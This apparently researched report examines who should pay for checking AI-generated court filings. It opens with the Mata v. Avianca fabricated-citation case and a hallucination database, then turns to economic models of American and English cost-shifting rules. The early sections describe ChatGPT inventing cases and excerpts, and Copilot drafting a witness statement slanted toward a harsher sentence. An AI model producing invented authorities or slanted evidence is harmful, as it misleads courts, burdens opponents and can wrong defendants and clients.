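# Who should pay for checking AI-generated material when the parties are opponents

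## The checking problem and the parties to it

Generative AI programs such as ChatGPT can write a legal brief or a witness statement in minutes. The text tends to look competent whether or not it is accurate, and checking it usually requires a person to look up the sources and read them. When the reader works for the writer, they can agree on who does the checking, but opponents in a lawsuit cannot, so they need a rule for who checks and who pays. Courts have dealt with this problem in public since 2023, and most of the evidence about it comes from them.

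The problem became widely known through an ordinary injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that sets a two-year limit for claims over international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases to support the argument that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. His firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which supplied decisions that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023, without reading any of the cases in it.

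Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they had been "unable to locate most of the case law" and named seven decisions they could not find. The court ran its own search, failed to find several of them, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the cases. They filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, confirmed that it was not genuine. Mata's lawyers did not admit where the cases had come from until May 25.

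In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the plaintiff's two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty to the court. Avianca's lawyers had not asked for their fees, and Castel awarded none, so Avianca's side bore the cost of exposing the fabricated cases.

### The four roles

The developer, in this case OpenAI, makes and supplies the AI system. The filer uses the system's output and submits it to an opponent or a court. Two lawyers shared that role in *Mata*, one questioning the chatbot and the other signing the brief. Often the filer is a self-represented litigant, someone without a lawyer. The opponent must answer the material. The court must rule on it, and the public pays for the court's work.

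A client is on the filer's side but does not necessarily share the fault. Castel noted that fake cases can also harm the client, who may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported.

In this report, a setting is adversarial when the filer gains if an error goes unnoticed and the opponent cannot safely ignore the material. A junior lawyer's memo to a partner in the same firm doesn't fit, because an invented case in it hurts both of them, and the firm pays for the check whichever of them makes it. In *Mata*, the invented cases favored one side on the point that could decide the whole claim. If *Varghese* had passed as real, Mata could have cited a federal appeals court for the view that bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit. Avianca could hardly leave that unanswered and hope the judge would check the case.

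The gain does not depend on an intention to cheat, because a careless filer leaves the opponent with the same work as a dishonest one. Castel accepted that the lawyers had not submitted the cases for financial gain or out of animus, but he found bad faith in their conduct, including what they did after others had questioned the cases.

### The kinds of error

A fabricated authority is a cited case, statute or quotation that does not exist. An invented quotation from a real case needs separate treatment because looking up the case's name will not expose it. A brief may cite a real source, without misquoting it, for something the source does not support. A filing may also contain false factual claims or evidence, such as a witness statement that does not reflect what the witness knows.

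*Mata* had the first three kinds of error. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions on AI errors, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases for it. ("Hallucination" is the usual name for false content generated by AI.) The fake *Varghese* decision itself cited *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court case, for a quotation that does not appear there, and *Begier v. IRS*, another real case, on a bankruptcy issue it does not discuss. Castel found that only one of the real cases cited in the brief fully supported the lawyers' point, and one more did so in part.

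An existence check means looking up whether a cited source or quotation is real. A support check means reading a real source to see whether it says what the filer cites it for. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free citation lookup run by the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. The lookup shows whether a case exists and where to read it. To catch a misstated case, Hicks prescribes a careful read, which takes longer. Finding out whether a later court has overturned a real case requires a citator, a service that tracks what later courts have done with a decision.

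The mix of these errors seems to be changing. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. If that is right, looking up case names will catch a shrinking share of the errors in AI-written briefs.

Factual claims are hard to check by looking them up. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) relays an account of an English assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement "to achieve the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in that way. A defendant cannot look up in a public register what the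 witness actually said or felt. Factual errors also appear alongside invented citations. For a Maryland case of January 2026, Charlotin lists one invented case, one fabricated exhibit or submission, and four misrepresented ones.

AI drafts also contain errors that hurt the filer. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The filer has every reason to find these mistakes, and the opponent has no reason to mention them. The dispute over who should pay concerns errors that favor the filer.

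### Who must check, who pays and who bears the loss

People who argue about AI errors often conflate three questions: who must check the material, who pays for the check, and who bears the loss if an error remains.

In *Mata* the duty to check lay with the filer. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer or unrepresented party who files a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports its legal claims. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation. He looked for *Varghese*, could not find it, and did not disclose this.

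Avianca's lawyers and then the court, rather than the filers, bore the checking cost, which is the time and money needed to find out whether a piece of material is accurate, including the work of confirming and reporting an error. Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases and wrote up the result. The court then did its own search, issued two orders to produce the decisions, held a hearing, and wrote a long opinion that traced several false citations to the real cases at those page numbers. In *LeTennier*, which the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* discusses, a New York appeals court described the same pattern, in which opposing counsel and the court may spend many hours sorting the true from the false when filers do not confirm AI output.

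If the court had accepted the invented cases, Avianca would have borne much of the loss, because it would have gone on defending a claim that it said was out of time. People outside the case could also have been harmed. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his opinion as a warning and marked it as not to be cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, still added its full text at first, with working links to the citations inside it. They removed the text within days, but an invented case that a judge had relied on would have carried no warning against citing it.

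So a rule can settle one of these matters and leave the others open. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Such a requirement puts the duty on the filer. A prudent opponent may well distrust the verification and check anyway, but the requirement does not by itself entitle that opponent to repayment.

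### The general rules on legal costs

Most checking cost is lawyers' time, and legal systems already have rules about who pays for that.

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. It is the default in the United States, and statutes and contracts make exceptions to it.

Under the English rule, also called "loser pays", the losing party pays the winner's reasonable legal costs as well as its own. Courts decide which costs are reasonable, so the winner often recovers less than it spent.

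One-way shifting lets only one side, usually the claimant, recover its legal costs from the other if it wins. A claimant who loses pays only its own lawyers. Many American civil rights statutes and the English rules for personal injury claims work roughly like this.

Fault-based cost shifting makes a party or lawyer pay the costs caused by their own improper conduct, whoever wins the case. In American federal courts, Rule 11 lets a judge award the other side its reasonable expenses "directly resulting from the violation", but only if someone requests it by motion. Another statute, section 1927, covers lawyers who multiply proceedings unreasonably and vexatiously.

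To see the differences, suppose each side spends a reasonable $50,000 on lawyers. The defendant spends $5,000 of that exposing false citations that the plaintiff's lawyer should never have filed. The table shows what each side ends up paying.

| Rule | If the plaintiff wins | If the defendant wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | Plaintiff $50,000, defendant $50,000 | Plaintiff $50,000, defendant $50,000 |
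| English | Plaintiff $0, defendant $100,000 | Plaintiff $100,000, defendant $0 |
| One-way, for plaintiffs | Plaintiff $0, defendant $100,000 | Plaintiff $50,000, defendant $50,000 |
| American plus fault-based shifting | Plaintiff's side $55,000, defendant $45,000 | Plaintiff's side $55,000, defendant $45,000 |

In the last row, the plaintiff's lawyer may personally pay the extra $5,000. Courts can also adjust a loser-pays award to reflect fault. Charlotin lists an Israeli case from January 2026 in which a lawyer cited an invented decision, and the court denied that side its legal costs even though it had won.

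### How many cases there are

Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the subject. Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded the entries and counted 2,184 cases worldwide as of October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587, a number that has grown quickly. The worldwide total had reached 2,334 by November 23, when Robert (2026) profiled Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

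Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Many entries end in a warning, and Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded for only 116 of the 587 American lawyer cases. Not every entry begins with a chatbot. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the court attributed a non-existent citation to the lawyer's reliance on Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and declined to impose sanctions.

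None of this gives an error rate. An error enters the count only if it gets past the filer, someone catches it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Searchers also miss some decisions. In early June 2026 Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while the UNC Law Library counted 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw using the warning labels those services attach to such decisions.

Nobody knows the denominator either, which is the number of filings that contain AI-written text. Clio, which sells software to law firms, estimates a rate in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. It divides about 955 American cases from the database by some 40 million cases filed in the United States since the start of 2023, and gets one in 41,000. But an unknown and perhaps large share of those 40 million cases involved no AI, and Clio concedes that the numerator covers only errors that someone caught,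 so the true rate among AI-assisted briefs could be far higher.

Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. He credits the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks that, all things considered, there are not that many cases. Some of the fall is probably real, but late discovery may exaggerate it. The four figures total 1,390, leaving 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), published two days before the end of that year, put the total at 712. If the quarterly figures go by date of decision, more than 200 older decisions came to light afterwards, and the counts for the latest quarters will presumably rise in the same way. A shift from inventing cases to misdescribing real ones would also lower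 the count without making briefs more accurate, since misdescriptions are harder to catch.

The largest gap in the evidence on who should pay is the cost of checking citations that turn out to be genuine. An opponent who looks up forty citations and finds them all genuine has still paid for forty lookups, but no court writes a decision about it.

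## How the American and English rules change filing, spending and settlement

How much a party spends on checking an opponent's material depends partly on who ends up paying its lawyers. Economists have compared the American and English rules since around 1970, mostly by asking how each rule affects the decision to sue, the amount each side spends, and the choice between settlement and trial. *Indemnity of Legal Fees* (Katz, 1998) surveys this work.

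The basic model has three quantities: the chance p that the plaintiff wins, the award A that a winning plaintiff receives, and the cost c that each side pays its lawyers if the case goes to trial. The parties are risk-neutral, so they value an even chance of $100 at $50. Under the model's English rule, the loser pays all of the winner's costs. Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* that, in practice, the winner of a British patent case generally recovers about half to two-thirds of what it spent.

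### Whether to sue

Under the American rule, a plaintiff expects to receive pA and is certain to pay c. Suing is worthwhile if pA > c, or equivalently if p > c/A.

Under the English rule, the plaintiff pays nothing after a win and 2c after a loss, so the expected cost is (1−p)2c. Suing is worthwhile if the expected award, pA, is greater than this cost, which means p must exceed 2c/(A+2c). Steven Shavell published this comparison in 1982.

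With costs of $20,000 a side, the plaintiff needs these chances of winning:

| Award | American rule | English rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | above 20% | above 29% |
| $40,000 | above 50% | above 50% |
| $25,000 | above 80% | above 62% |
| $15,000 | never worth suing | above 73% |

The English rule makes suing cheaper for anyone whose chance of winning is better than even, because their expected cost, (1−p)2c, is then less than the c they would pay under the American rule. It therefore favors strong claims for small sums, while the American rule favors claims for large sums that are unlikely to win. Katz gives the extreme example of a defective ballpoint pen. Nobody would sue over the price of a pen at their own expense, but a buyer who is sure to recover the legal fees can credibly threaten to.

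The same arithmetic applies to a defendant deciding whether to defend. Under the American rule, a weak defense against a large claim may be worth its cost, while the English rule makes it easier to pay for a strong defense against a small claim.

This partly supports the English rule on grounds of fairness. But the claims it encourages are expensive to try relative to what is at stake, and it deters some claims that are unlikely to win but would have clarified the law.

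The break-even point moves when the two sides' costs differ. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, show that the plaintiff does better under the English rule only if p, the chance of winning, exceeds the defendant's share of the two sides' combined costs. A plaintiff who spends $10,000 against a defendant's $30,000 does better under it only with a chance above 75%. A filer who drafts cheaply with AI against an opponent who checks by hand would also need a high chance of winning.

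Several things complicate the filing result. Risk-averse plaintiffs may not bring even good claims under the English rule, because a loss costs them twice as much. But the rule can also attract speculative suits, because it widens the range of possible outcomes. For a plaintiff who can drop a suit cheaply after a bad start, a wider range makes the suit more valuable, much like a financial option. The rule can help a defendant resist a frivolous claim, but only if both sides know that the claim is frivolous. Katz argues that the rule may do little to stop such claims if it takes a trial to find that out.

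The main field evidence comes from Florida, which applied a loser-pays rule to medical malpractice claims between 1980 and 1985. The state's medical association supported the law, then backed its repeal after plaintiffs won a series of expensive and well-publicized cases. Edward Snyder and James Hughes compared insurers' records of closed claims and found in 1990 that plaintiffs dropped 53.9% of claims under the English rule and 43.5% under the American. *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995) examined the remaining claims. Under the English rule, plaintiffs won 21.6% of trials, compared with 11.4% under the American, and received larger awards and settlements. This fits the prediction that plaintiffs drop weak claims when the loser pays.

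Helland and Yoon reanalyzed Florida cases using more years of data. To be sure which rule applied, they kept only cases in which the injury and the filing fell under the same rule. In their sample, plaintiffs dropped 32.9% of cases under the English rule and 35.6% under the American rule. When they used the earlier study's period and its method of assigning cases to a rule, the gap widened, to 49.6% against 57.7%. Neither comparison reproduced the best-known Florida finding on dropped claims.

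The finding on the value of the remaining cases held up better. Helland and Yoon could not tell which tried cases would have settled under the American rule, so they calculated awards under the most and least favorable assumptions about them. They estimated a median trial award of between $334,639 and $685,172 in 2011 dollars under the English rule, compared with $225,071 under the American rule. In the published version, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule*, they also found that average and median settlements rose. Larger payments may mean stronger claims, as the model predicts, but they may also mean that higher legal costs drove out people with small injuries, a possibility Hughes and Snyder acknowledged.

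England later ran something close to the reverse experiment. In October 2010 its Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, which hears smaller patent, trademark and copyright disputes, capped the winner's recoverable costs for the trial on liability at £50,000. The cap moved the court partway from the English rule toward the American one. The High Court, which hears larger cases of the same kinds, kept full cost shifting. Helmers and colleagues examined the paper files of both courts for 2007 to 2013, using the High Court as the comparison.

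The researchers expected the cap to matter mainly in patent cases, where the average costs award was £37,000, compared with £18,000 in other cases. Patent filings in the smaller court rose from 8 in 2010 to 25 in 2011. High Court patent filings also rose that year, from 43 to 84, partly because of a burst of litigation among technology companies. Allowing for that, they estimated that the cap raised patent filings by about 65% relative to the High Court. They found no clear overall rise in other types of case.

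No one could have predicted the direction of that change from the theory alone. A cap discourages suing by lowering what a plaintiff can recover after a win, but it also encourages suing by lowering what the plaintiff owes after a loss. In this court the second effect seems to have been larger.

Alaska is the only American state that routinely awards legal fees to the winner, and has done so since 1900. Tort suits (claims for injury and similar wrongs) make up about 5% of its civil cases, half the national average. This is at most weak evidence that the rule discourages tort suits, because Alaska differs from other states in many ways and has no recent period without the rule for comparison.

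### How much to spend

The filing model treats c as fixed, but each side chooses how much to spend, and the cost rule affects that choice. Ronald Braeutigam, Bruce Owen and John Panzar proved the main result in 1984, and Katz explained it in 1987. If the plaintiff spends x and the defendant spends y, the plaintiff's chance of winning, p, rises with x and falls with y. One more dollar of x raises p by p_x.

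Under the American rule the plaintiff expects pA − x. She keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

p_x·A = 1

Under the English rule she expects pA − (1−p)(x+y), because she pays both sides' costs if she loses and nothing if she wins. She now stops where:

p_x·(A+x+y) = 1−p

On the left side of the plaintiff's condition, the stakes rise from A to A+x+y, because winning also saves her from paying both sets of lawyers. On the right side, the expected cost of a dollar of effort falls from $1 to 1−p, because the defendant will reimburse it with probability p. Both changes push her to spend more. The defendant's condition changes in the same way, except that a dollar of effort has an expected cost of p for him.

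Suppose the award is $100,000, each side has committed $20,000, and each is equally likely to win. Under the American rule, another $1,000 of legal research pays for itself if it raises the plaintiff's chance of winning by one percentage point. Under the English rule, it needs to raise that chance by only about 0.36 of a point.

Checking the other side's citations is spending of this kind. Suppose a defendant in the same case can check forty citations for $1,000. Under the American rule, the check is worth doing only if he expects it to cut the plaintiff's chance of winning by at least one percentage point. Under the English rule, about a third of a point is enough, so he will check more. If he wins, he also recovers the cost of checking citations that turned out to be genuine, provided the court considers that cost reasonable.

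The discount depends on how likely each party thinks it is to win, so a party who feels sure of winning expects to pay almost nothing for lawyers. The discount is also larger for the side with the stronger case. Katz notes that if both parties put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 90%, an extra dollar of legal spending costs the plaintiff an expected 10 cents and the defendant an expected 90 cents.

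One side may still spend less under the English rule, because heavy spending by its opponent can discourage it from competing. But Braeutigam, Owen and Panzar showed that the two sides' total spending must rise if each takes the other's spending as given.

How far spending rises under the English rule depends on how much effort can change the result. If the merits alone decide the case, as Charles Plott showed in 1987, the cost rule makes no difference to spending. If effort alone decides it, spending under the English rule grows without limit. Suppose the plaintiff's chance of winning, p, equals her share of total spending, x/(x+y). Her expected return under the English rule is then pA − y, the expected award minus the defendant's spending. She can therefore raise her chance of winning by spending more, without raising her expected costs.

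In a less extreme example, evenly balanced merits account for four-fifths of the result and each side's share of spending accounts for the rest, so p = 0.4 + 0.2·x/(x+y). With a $100,000 award, each side spends $5,000 under the American rule and $12,500 under the English rule.

Katz's own 1987 simulation gave a rise of similar size: a switch to the English rule would increase spending per case by roughly 125%. He based this on two numbers from a survey of American civil litigation, the ratio of legal spending to the amount at stake and the rate at which spending grows with the stakes. The increase will be smaller where courts limit repayment to reasonable costs, since a party cannot count on recovering extravagant bills.

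Field evidence that the English rule raises spending is weaker than the theory. Snyder and Hughes found that Florida's rule added $13,214 to the defense costs of a tried case and $7,632 to those of a settled one, in 1980 dollars. Helland and Yoon could not confirm this. They put the average defense cost of cases that did not settle at $45,995 under the American rule and between $21,478 and $52,976 under the English rule, a range too wide to show whether costs rose or fell. In England, Helmers and colleagues found that larger plaintiffs spent less once the cap was in place, as the model predicts. However, their analysis of spending and outcomes rests on few cases, with 15 patent cases in the capped court before the reform and 52 after it.

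The English rule may discourage spending that forces the opponent to spend too. In American discovery, the exchange of information before trial, a party can send a standard list of burdensome questions for very little money and leave the other side with a large bill. Suppose each extra dollar the plaintiff spends makes the defendant spend another v dollars, and the plaintiff wins with probability p. Under the American rule, her extra dollar costs her $1. Under the English rule, she pays nothing if she wins and 1+v dollars if she loses, so her expected cost is (1−p)(1+v). With even chances and v = 10, that is $5.50. Katz thinks fee shifting may substantially deter this kind of abuse. A cheaply written brief full of citations that the opponent must look up imposes costs in much the same way.

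### Whether to settle

The usual explanation for trials is that the two sides disagree about who will win. Let P be the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning, D the defendant's estimate of that same chance, and 2c their combined costs.

Under the American rule, the plaintiff will accept any offer above PA − c, and the defendant will pay anything up to DA + c. A settlement is possible if the plaintiff's minimum is below the defendant's maximum, which simplifies to:

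(P−D)A < 2c

The parties can settle if they disagree about the expected award by less than the combined legal costs they would save.

Under the English rule, the plaintiff's minimum is PA − (1−P)2c and the defendant's maximum is D(A+2c). Now a settlement is possible if:

(P−D)A / (1−P+D) < 2c

If the plaintiff is more optimistic about her case than the defendant is, P exceeds D. This makes the divisor less than one and the condition harder to meet.

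Suppose a plaintiff will be awarded $100,000 if she wins, and each side has costs of $20,000. She puts her chance of winning at 65%, and the defendant puts it at 35%.

| | American rule | English rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Award the plaintiff expects | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Legal costs the plaintiff expects | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| Least the plaintiff will accept | $45,000 | $51,000 |
| Award the defendant expects to pay | $35,000 | $35,000 |
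| Legal costs the defendant expects | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| Most the defendant will pay | $55,000 | $49,000 |

Under the American rule, the case can settle for anything between $45,000 and $55,000, because the $30,000 disagreement is smaller than the $40,000 in costs. Under the English rule, the left side of the condition is $30,000/0.7, or $42,857, which is above $40,000, so the parties go to trial. Each thinks the other will probably pay the lawyers, so together they expect to pay only $28,000 of the $40,000 in costs.

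The effect grows with legal costs. Donohue (1991), in *The Effects of Fee Shifting on the Settlement Rate*, assumes that the two sides' combined costs equal half the award, which he considers roughly typical of injury cases. A case then goes to trial only if the two estimates differ by more than 50 percentage points under the American rule, or more than 33 under the English rule.

Even when these conditions allow a settlement, parties often fail to reach one. Shapard (1984), in *The Influence of Rules Respecting Recovery of Attorneys' Fees on Settlement*, works through a $100,000 claim in which the parties estimate the plaintiff's chances at 60% and 50% and expect to spend $22,000 between them. Both rules leave a range of acceptable settlements, $12,000 wide under the American rule and $9,800 wide under the English. Shapard doubts that a rule that makes settlement possible in more cases will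 necessarily produce more settlements.

Donohue's more basic objection is that parties can agree to replace the cost rule the law gives them. In the example, suppose the American rule applies and a mediator suggests settling for $50,000. Under the English rule, the plaintiff expects to win $51,000 at trial and the defendant expects to lose $49,000. Both would rather sign a contract for a loser-pays trial than settle, so the case goes to trial whichever rule the law supplies. The logic is sound, but Donohue found virtually no evidence that litigants make such contracts.

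Risk aversion makes settlement more likely. Under the American rule, the plaintiff in the example ends up either $80,000 ahead or $20,000 behind. Under the English rule, she ends up either $100,000 ahead or $40,000 behind. The two sides are only $2,000 apart under the English rule, so they can still settle if each would give up a little over $1,000 to avoid the risk of trial.

Higher spending has the same effect, since it makes a trial more expensive for both sides. If the English rule raised the combined costs from $40,000 to just over $42,857, or by about 7%, settlement would again be possible. In Katz's simulation, the rise was 125%. John Hause included the effect of higher spending in a 1989 simulation and concluded that the English rule would increase settlement on balance. Philip Hersch, using a different assumption about how litigants respond to each other, found a smaller increase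 in 1990. But neither took his inputs from data. When Donohue repeated Hause's calculation with figures he thought more plausible, the English rule led to more trials.

The optimism explanation does not account for why two people who have heard each other's case in negotiations would keep such different estimates. Later models assume instead that one side knows something the other does not. In Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model, the defendant knows how likely he is to lose, and the plaintiff, who doesn't, makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. Defendants with weak cases pay, and those with strong cases refuse and go to trial.

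Helmers and colleagues give a general formula for this model. Suppose the award and costs are as before, and defendants' chances of losing are spread evenly between 30% and 90%. Under the American rule, the plaintiff's best demand is $70,000, and two-thirds of defendants accept it. Under the English rule, her best demand is $86,000, and just under half accept. Because the verdict also determines who pays the legal costs under the English rule, strong and weak defendants differ more in what they expect to pay, so the plaintiff has more to gain from holding out for a high figure.

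The effect of the American and English rules on settlement depends on what the parties know. If they agree about who will win and disagree only about the size of the award, the condition for settlement is the same under both rules. In *Optimal Fee-Shifting Rules*, Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno (2016) study cases in which each side holds evidence that the other has not seen and both make offers at the same time. Each side allows for what the other may know and adjusts the amount it asks for or offers, and the parties settle just as often under either rule.

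Don Coursey and Linda Stanley tested the effect of risk in a laboratory in 1988. They paired students at the University of Wyoming and gave each pair tokens to divide and exchange for cash. If a pair ran out of time, a random draw divided the tokens, and the pair lost 40% of the tokens' total value as the cost of a "trial". The two students shared that loss equally in the American-rule version, while in the English-rule version the student who did worse in the draw paid all of it. Pairs settled more often under the English version.

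The students knew the odds of the draw, however, which left little room for the optimism or private information that makes the English rule discourage settlement in the models. The experiment shows that risk aversion can matter, but not whether it outweighs optimism and private information in a real lawsuit.

The Florida studies also disagree about settlement rates. Among claims that plaintiffs did not drop, Snyder and Hughes found that 87.6% settled under the English rule and 81.1% under the American. Helland and Yoon found 74.2% under the English rule and 79.4% under the American. The results may differ partly because Helland and Yoon counted cases that a judge decided without a full trial, and Snyder and Hughes apparently did not.

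The two studies may also disagree less than these figures suggest. Snyder and Hughes found that plaintiffs disproportionately dropped claims that would otherwise have been likely to go to trial. Once they held case characteristics constant, the English rule made a trial more likely, which is also the direction of Helland and Yoon's result. Helland and Yoon's ranges for awards and costs depend on that direction. Helland and Yoon assume that any two parties who would settle under the English rule would also settle under the American rule, but sufficiently risk-averse parties would violate that assumption.

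Evidence from elsewhere points the same way. After England capped recoverable costs, smaller plaintiffs settled more often and won less often, though this finding also rests on few cases. Gary Fournier and Thomas Zuehlke used a national survey of federal lawsuits filed between 1979 and 1981 and found that cases under loser-pays rules were less likely to settle. Few of their cases fell under such rules, and those came from a handful of specialized areas of law.

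One-way shifting may have a similar effect. Stewart Schwab and Theodore Eisenberg studied a 1976 American statute that let successful plaintiffs recover their fees in certain constitutional claims. Trials increased relative to other federal civil cases, while the number of lawsuits hardly changed. Katz takes this as a sign that plaintiffs bargained harder, although the effects were small and some courts already awarded fees before the statute.

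### The effect on total cost

Katz concluded that economists could not reliably predict whether the English rule would raise or lower the total cost of litigation, though its supporters often expect savings. The total depends on how many people sue, how many of their cases go to trial, and how much the parties spend on each case. In the models, the only clear effect is that spending per case rises. Filing may rise or fall, depending on the mix of strong and weak claims, large and small awards, and cautious and bold litigants. The effect on settlement depends on whether optimism and private information outweigh risk aversion and higher legal bills, which theory alone cannot determine.

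Higher spending per case discourages some people from suing and leads others to settle, so fewer cases are litigated. If Katz's figure of 125% were right, the number of litigated cases would have to fall by more than 56% before total spending on them went down. Snyder and Hughes estimated that the English rule in Florida reduced the number of litigated cases on balance, but that total spending on litigation still rose.

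A lower total would not necessarily be an improvement either. Some lawsuits resolve a point of law that helps people who were never involved, while others mostly take up court time at public expense. Under either rule, the parties have little reason to consider those effects. The prospect of being sued also affects how careful people are, so a rule that reduced legal spending could increase the losses from carelessness by more than it saved.

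## How cost rules change the care taken to avoid errors

The filing, spending and settlement models all begin after something has gone wrong, but cost rules also matter earlier, because a person who expects to pay for a mistake has more reason to avoid it. Economists have analyzed this effect mainly for accidents, where care means, for example, driving slowly or servicing a machine. For a filer, care means checking a brief before submitting it, and the harm is the loss a false citation causes the opponent and others.

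### Harms too small to pursue

Suppose an accident is equally likely to do any amount of damage from $0 to $20,000, and the victim must spend $10,000 to prove that the injurer is liable. Under the American rule, nobody sues over less than $10,000. The average accident does $10,000 of damage, but the injurer pays an average of only $7,500 in compensation, because half of all accidents never lead to a claim. He can therefore ignore a quarter of the harm when he decides whether a precaution is worth its price.

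Under the English rule, a victim who is certain to win will get her legal costs back, so she can sue over any amount. The injurer then faces the full cost of the accidents he causes, as Susan Rose-Ackerman and Mark Geistfeld showed in 1987 and Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld in 1988. Both results assume that courts never make mistakes. Katz notes that under a negligence rule, which makes injurers liable only if they fail to take reasonable care, the threat of a lawsuit alone would lead everyone to take that care. Victims would then have nothing to sue over.

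The English rule also protects people who were careful. Under the American rule, a careful defendant pays his own lawyers even if he wins. He may take more precautions than are worthwhile, or give up a useful activity, to stay out of court.

False citations often cause small harms of this kind. Suppose an opponent spends $1,500 exposing a false citation, and asking the court for reimbursement would cost another $5,000 that the opponent could not recover. The opponent will not ask, and the filer will have less reason to check the next brief.

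### When courts make mistakes

The English rule lets victims pursue small harms only if they are sure of winning. In the filing model, if a case costs each side $2,000, a plaintiff with a 90% chance of winning won't sue over less than about $444 under the English rule. That is far less than the minimum of about $2,222 under the American rule. If her chance is 60%, the minimums are about $2,667 under the English rule and $3,333 under the American rule.

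Courts' mistakes also reduce the reward for being careful. Suppose the award is $10,000, each side's legal costs are $2,000, and courts hold careless injurers liable 80% of the time and careful ones 30% of the time. It is then worthwhile for victims to sue both kinds of injurer under either rule. The table shows what an injurer expects to pay after an accident, including legal costs. With perfect courts, nobody sues a careful injurer.

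| | American rule | English rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect courts, careless injurer | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| Perfect courts, careful injurer | $0 | $0 |
| Fallible courts, careless injurer | $10,000 | $11,200 |
| Fallible courts, careful injurer | $5,000 | $4,200 |

When courts can err, being careful saves $5,000 instead of $12,000 under the American rule, and $7,000 instead of $14,000 under the English rule. The English rule preserves more of the incentive because the legal costs, as well as the award, depend on the verdict. But $7,000 could still be too little to induce a worthwhile precaution, or enough to induce a wasteful one. Ivan P'ng in 1987, and Polinsky and Steven Shavell in 1989, showed that neither rule produces ideal incentives once courts can err.

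According to Katz, the underlying difficulty is that two things need adjusting: how careful people are and how often they sue. If the victim receives exactly what the injurer pays, that one amount has to control both.

### Separating what the wrongdoer pays from what the victim receives

Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, proposed using two amounts. The injurer pays y, the victim receives x, and the government keeps any surplus or makes up any shortfall. In their model each side pays its own lawyers, and some victims can sue more cheaply than others. A victim sues if her legal costs are below x. Let F(x) be the share of victims who sue, and b the injurer's own legal costs. An accident then costs the injurer an average of:

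F(x) × (y + b)

An injurer's care depends only on the product of x and y, so the court can raise y and lower x while keeping the product the same. Injurers are then as careful as before, but fewer victims sue, so the parties spend less on lawyers.

For example, suppose victims' legal costs range evenly from $0 to $20,000 and the injurer's are $2,000. If the injurer pays $10,000 and the victim receives all of it, half of victims sue, and an accident costs the injurer an average of $6,000. If the injurer instead pays $18,000 and the victim receives $6,000, only 30% of victims sue. An accident still costs the injurer $6,000 on average, but the two sides' combined legal costs fall from $3,500 per accident to $1,500.

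Because the same step reduces legal costs from any starting point, Polinsky and Che conclude that the injurer should pay as much as his wealth, or fairness, allows. The right award to the victim may be lower or higher than this payment. For trivial harms it should be close to zero, since lawsuits would cost more than the extra care is worth. For very serious harms it should exceed what the injurer can pay, although they warn that publicly subsidizing the difference would tempt people to invent accidents.

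Some American states already split punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. When Polinsky and Che wrote, plaintiffs kept 67% of them in Colorado and 40% in Florida, and the rest went to public funds.

In *Mata*, the lawyers paid a $5,000 penalty and Avianca received nothing. Avianca still had a reason to look for the missing cases because they threatened its defense. An opponent who finds a fabricated authority on a minor point has no such reason to spend money reporting it. If all penalties go to the court, filers may well never hear about such errors.

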